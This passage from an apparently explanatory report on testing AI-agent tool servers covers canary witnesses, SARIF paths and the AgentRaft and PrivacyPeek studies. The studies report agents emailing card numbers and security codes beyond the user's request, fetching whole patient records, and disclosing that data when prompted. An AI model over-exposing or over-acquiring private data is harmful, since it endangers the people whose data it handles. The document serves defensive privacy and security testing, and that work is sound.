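If a real secret still appears, the tester has to remove it from the snippet, the transcript and the output summary. Searching for the secret's text will miss a base64 copy. Replacing the secret with a description such as "value of `GITHUB_TOKEN`, 40 characters" keeps the useful information. Publishing a hash instead is risky for short passwords, since anyone can hash a list of common passwords and compare the results. The owner should also change the secret, because redacting the report does not remove the secret from a model provider's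 records.

Redaction prevents the reader from comparing the source with the output. The tester can solve this by repeating the call with a canary and publishing that run.

### How SARIF records a path

*Static Analysis Results Interchange Format (SARIF) Version 2.1.0 Errata 01* (2023) is the corrected edition of a standard for recording what static analysers find. The standards body OASIS published SARIF so that developers could combine results from tools that would otherwise each use a different format.

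In SARIF, a `codeFlow` describes a route through a program. It contains one or more `threadFlow` objects, each with a list of code locations in the order the program would reach them. For the weather tool, the list could start where line 2 reads the key, continue to the request on line 3 and end at `reply.url` on line 5. According to GitHub's *About SARIF output*, CodeQL can fill in the `codeFlow` for a result if the query is declared as a "path-problem" query.

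SandScope's witness contains only the two ends of the route. A developer can see from it that the key reached the error message, but not which line put it there. A SARIF path lists the lines but does not need to contain any value the program produced.

A SARIF file could still record both the static path and the test that confirmed it, so a developer could read them in one place. The copy of the SARIF schema on Hugging Face has fields for the values of relevant expressions at the start of a path, and a tester could use them to store the canary and the call's arguments.

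SARIF also has more ways to handle duplicates. A result can include the number of times the analysis tool observed it, an identifier shared with logically identical results, and fingerprints that help recognise it in a later scan. CodeQL always bases one fingerprint on the code around the result. A witness has no code location, so its fingerprint would have to use the tool's name, the source's name and the JSONPath.

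### WhyFlow: how people understand taint findings

A long path can be hard to understand even when the format is clear. In *WhyFlow*, Yetiştiren, Kang and Kim (2026) tested whether a different display would help. Their tool draws the paths that CodeQL finds as a coloured graph. Users can also ask it predefined questions, such as why data does or does not reach a certain sink, and which sinks would become unreachable if a library function were a sanitiser.

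The study had 12 participants, most of them graduate students, who rated their familiarity with taint analysis at about 2 out of 5. They worked with 383 warnings about Apache Dubbo, a large Java project. Each participant answered eight questions with WhyFlow and eight with CodeQL's ordinary list of warnings, with 20 minutes for each set. The researchers varied the order of the tools and the question sets.

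| | WhyFlow | CodeQL's list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, averaged over all questions | 79% | 53% |
| Correct answers about the effect of adding a sanitiser | 42% | 8% |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 3.25 | 5.92 |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 4.25 | 2.08 |

The two percentages for correct answers are averages of the study's results for each question. Yetiştiren and colleagues report 21% higher accuracy, which appears to come from their completion rates of 92% and 71%.

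The comparison favours WhyFlow because six of the eight questions closely matched the six the tool can answer. Two security professionals who took the same test separately also gave more correct answers with WhyFlow, but one felt more rushed. The study covers one program and one competing display.

The sanitiser question is the most relevant one for repairing a leak because it concerns what a change would block. Most participants got it wrong even with the graph, so a developer who adds a sanitiser should run the test again instead of relying on reading the paths. Participants also answered questions only about how data could move, not whether a flow was a security fault, so the study does not show that a better display leads to better decisions about harm.

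### Five premises between a witness and a fault

*MCP-SandboxScan* warns readers not to treat witnesses as verified vulnerabilities. To conclude that a disclosure is a fault, a reviewer has to establish five things:

| Premise | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The text came from the source | A canary match that changes when the tester plants a new canary |
| The host passed the text to the model | A recording of the host's request to the model |
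| The user did not intend this | The user's request and any permissions they gave |
| The task did not require it | A way to complete the task correctly without the text |
| Harm could follow | What the real value would be, who could trigger the call and who could then obtain the value |

SandScope provides strong evidence for the first premise. The second is likely, because SandScope searches fields that hosts normally forward to the model. For a server that many people install, a likely route to the model may be reason enough for a fix.

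A scan has no user or task, so it cannot show whether the user intended the flow or the task needed it. A generator wrote the arguments, including the location `ARGt6Hn35RbJs` in the weather call. The reviewer has to consider what people would normally use the tool for, or examine a real conversation in which the flow occurred.

These premises concern disclosure. A reviewer worried about a hostile instruction in the returned text would instead ask who wrote the text and what the agent can do after reading it.

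### AgentRaft: what the user intended and the task needed

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, give intention and necessity a formal definition. They study "data over-exposure", in which an agent sends more data to an outside party than it should:

Over-exposed = (Sent ∖ (Necessary ∪ Intended)) ∩ Retrieved

Over-exposed data is any data the agent retrieved and sent that the user didn't want to send and the task didn't need. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to email the date and amount of a payment to an auditor. The agent reads a transaction record that also contains a card number and its security code, and it emails everything. The user wanted to send the date and amount, so the over-exposed data is the card number and security code.

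Data falls outside the definition if it is intended or necessary. If a user explicitly asks the agent to send the auditor the card number, that data is intended, even if the auditor doesn't need it.

The sink in this definition is a tool that contacts a third party, such as `send_email`. If the agent had emailed only the date and amount, there would be no over-exposure, even though the model had read the card number. A reviewer can apply the definition to a witness by replacing "Sent" with the contents of the tool result and "Retrieved" with the data the tool read. The card number is then over-exposed as soon as the file tool returns it to the model.

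AgentRaft, built by Lin and colleagues, looks for sequences of tools that could carry data from a private source to an outside party. It writes user requests that should trigger each sequence, runs them and records what the final tool receives. Three language models then vote on whether each piece of data was necessary, guided by privacy laws from the European Union, California and China.

Lin and colleagues collected 6,675 tools from a public directory to identify common uses. They then built four test agents with 121 functions in total, all running on GPT-5.1 and using synthetic data:

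| Level | Involved over-exposure |
|---|---|
| Tool sequences, with about five requests each | 347 of 608 (57%) |
| Individual requests | 1,158 of 3,035 (38%) |
| Data fields sent in those 1,158 requests | 1,803 of 2,756 (65%) |

The 57% is the share of sequences in which at least one request exposed too much, so the 38% is a better guide to how often a single request did. The 65% covers only requests that involved over-exposure, so it does not mean that agents over-expose two-thirds of everything they send. All three figures depend on the agents and requests tested, and are not estimates of how often people's real agents expose too much.

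Necessity is the hardest part to judge. In a sample of 400 requests that involved over-exposure, the voting models had a precision of 97.5% and a recall of 98.3% for individual fields, measured against human reviewers. The sample excluded requests that AgentRaft had classified as clean, so it cannot show how many problems the system missed.

Lin and colleagues attribute a large improvement over single models to voting, but their figures do not fit a simple majority vote. On about 94 necessary fields, the three models separately made 32, 38 and 42 false alarms, 112 in total, while the vote made 4. If two or more models had been wrong on only four fields, the three could have made at most 102 or 103 false alarms. The vote must therefore have used different answers from the single-model test, perhaps because the prompts differed or the models were run separately, so voting alone may not explain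 the improvement.

### PrivacyPeek: data the agent should not have acquired

AgentRaft's original definition leaves out data that the model reads but never sends. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that acquiring such data is already a privacy failure. Once the data is in the context, a careless later action or an attack can expose it.

Their benchmark has 1,182 synthetic cases in 16 domains, including medicine and finance. In one case, a user asks for a patient's fasting glucose and HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar. The agent can request just those two fields or the whole record, which also includes the patient's national identity number and home address. Other cases test whether the agent opens an unrelated file, reads old records when the user asked about today, or opens a document with a confidentiality warning.

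The researchers defined the minimum data for each case before running any model. An item counted as necessary only if the agent could not complete the task correctly without it. They then searched the tool results for data outside that minimum. After the task, they switched off the agent's tools and asked it a question designed to draw out the private information.

They tested ten models, half of which appear here:

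| Model | Completed the task | Acquired unnecessary private data | Disclosed private data when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.5% | 6.8% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.6% | 29.4% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85.7% | 20.6% | 25.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.5% | 52.0% | 57.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.0% | 48.2% | 51.9% |

Checking only the agents' answers would have missed much of the unnecessary data acquisition. Claude Sonnet 4 acquired unnecessary data in 52% of cases, but in nearly two-thirds of those its main answer did not reveal the private information. When asked for that information afterwards, the model disclosed it in about 88% of the cases where it had acquired unnecessary data and about 25% of the cases where it had not. This is consistent with the data remaining available in the context, though the two groups of cases differed in other ways, and the model may have guessed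 or inferred the answer in the 25%. The follow-up question is a stress test, so the rate does not measure how often such disclosures happen in normal use.

Zhang and colleagues define necessity strictly, which affects their results. They do not count data as necessary if it would only confirm an answer or give it context, although a careful human assistant might reasonably check a second record. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current agents may behave differently.

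Adding an instruction to protect private data to the system prompt reduced unnecessary acquisition but did not eliminate it. The rate fell from 48.2% to 36.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 20.6% to 11.8% for GPT-5.1. The researchers recommend limiting tools to the minimum data, as set by the workflow's owner and a privacy specialist.

PrivacyPeek also helps decide who should fix a flow. If the agent requests the whole record when two fields would do, the agent made a poor choice. The tool is at fault if it returns the whole record when the agent requested only two fields. The call's arguments show which case occurred, which is another reason to keep them in a witness record.

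### Four flows

In all four flows below, a canary match establishes the source and a host would probably forward the text, so the reviewer's decision depends on the other three premises.

| Flow | The user did not intend it | The task did not require it | Harm could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool lists environment variables | Usually true of most variables | True of variables irrelevant to the request | True if the list includes credentials |
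| A tool returns a file | False if the user chose the file | Depends on how much of the file the task needs | Depends on the contents and who chose the path |
| An error repeats an argument | Often true | Often true | Usually false, because the model already had the value |
| An error contains an API key | True | True | True if a real key can appear there |

In the June study's case of a leaked environment canary, SandScope had called a tool for inspecting the environment. The tool was expected to return a variable, so the witness alone does not prove a fault. However, such a tool can expose too much. If a developer asks why a program cannot find Python, the agent needs `PATH`, the variable that lists where to look for programs, but not a cloud password. A tool that returns every value for this request has a fault that its author could fix by making the caller name a variable and hiding the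 values of known credentials.

A witness for the file reader may only confirm that the tool works, since a model has to read a report to summarize it for a user. In the earlier example of the stranger's issue, the flow is a fault because the user did not ask for the deployment settings and the stranger could obtain the token. The server's output might look the same in both cases, so the reviewer needs the conversation that led to the call.

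The echoed argument usually does not meet the harm premise, unless it is a private answer, such as a password, that the user typed into a form outside the model's context.

The API key in the weather error is the strongest case for a fault. The user wanted a forecast, and the tool can report a failed request without including the key. Anyone who obtains the key could use the paid service at the owner's expense. However, the service refused the request after receiving an invented key, so a real one might not reach the same line of code. The tester can check this by sending a temporary valid key with a misspelt city, then cancel the key and remove it from the report. If the tool returns that key too, the flow is a fault.
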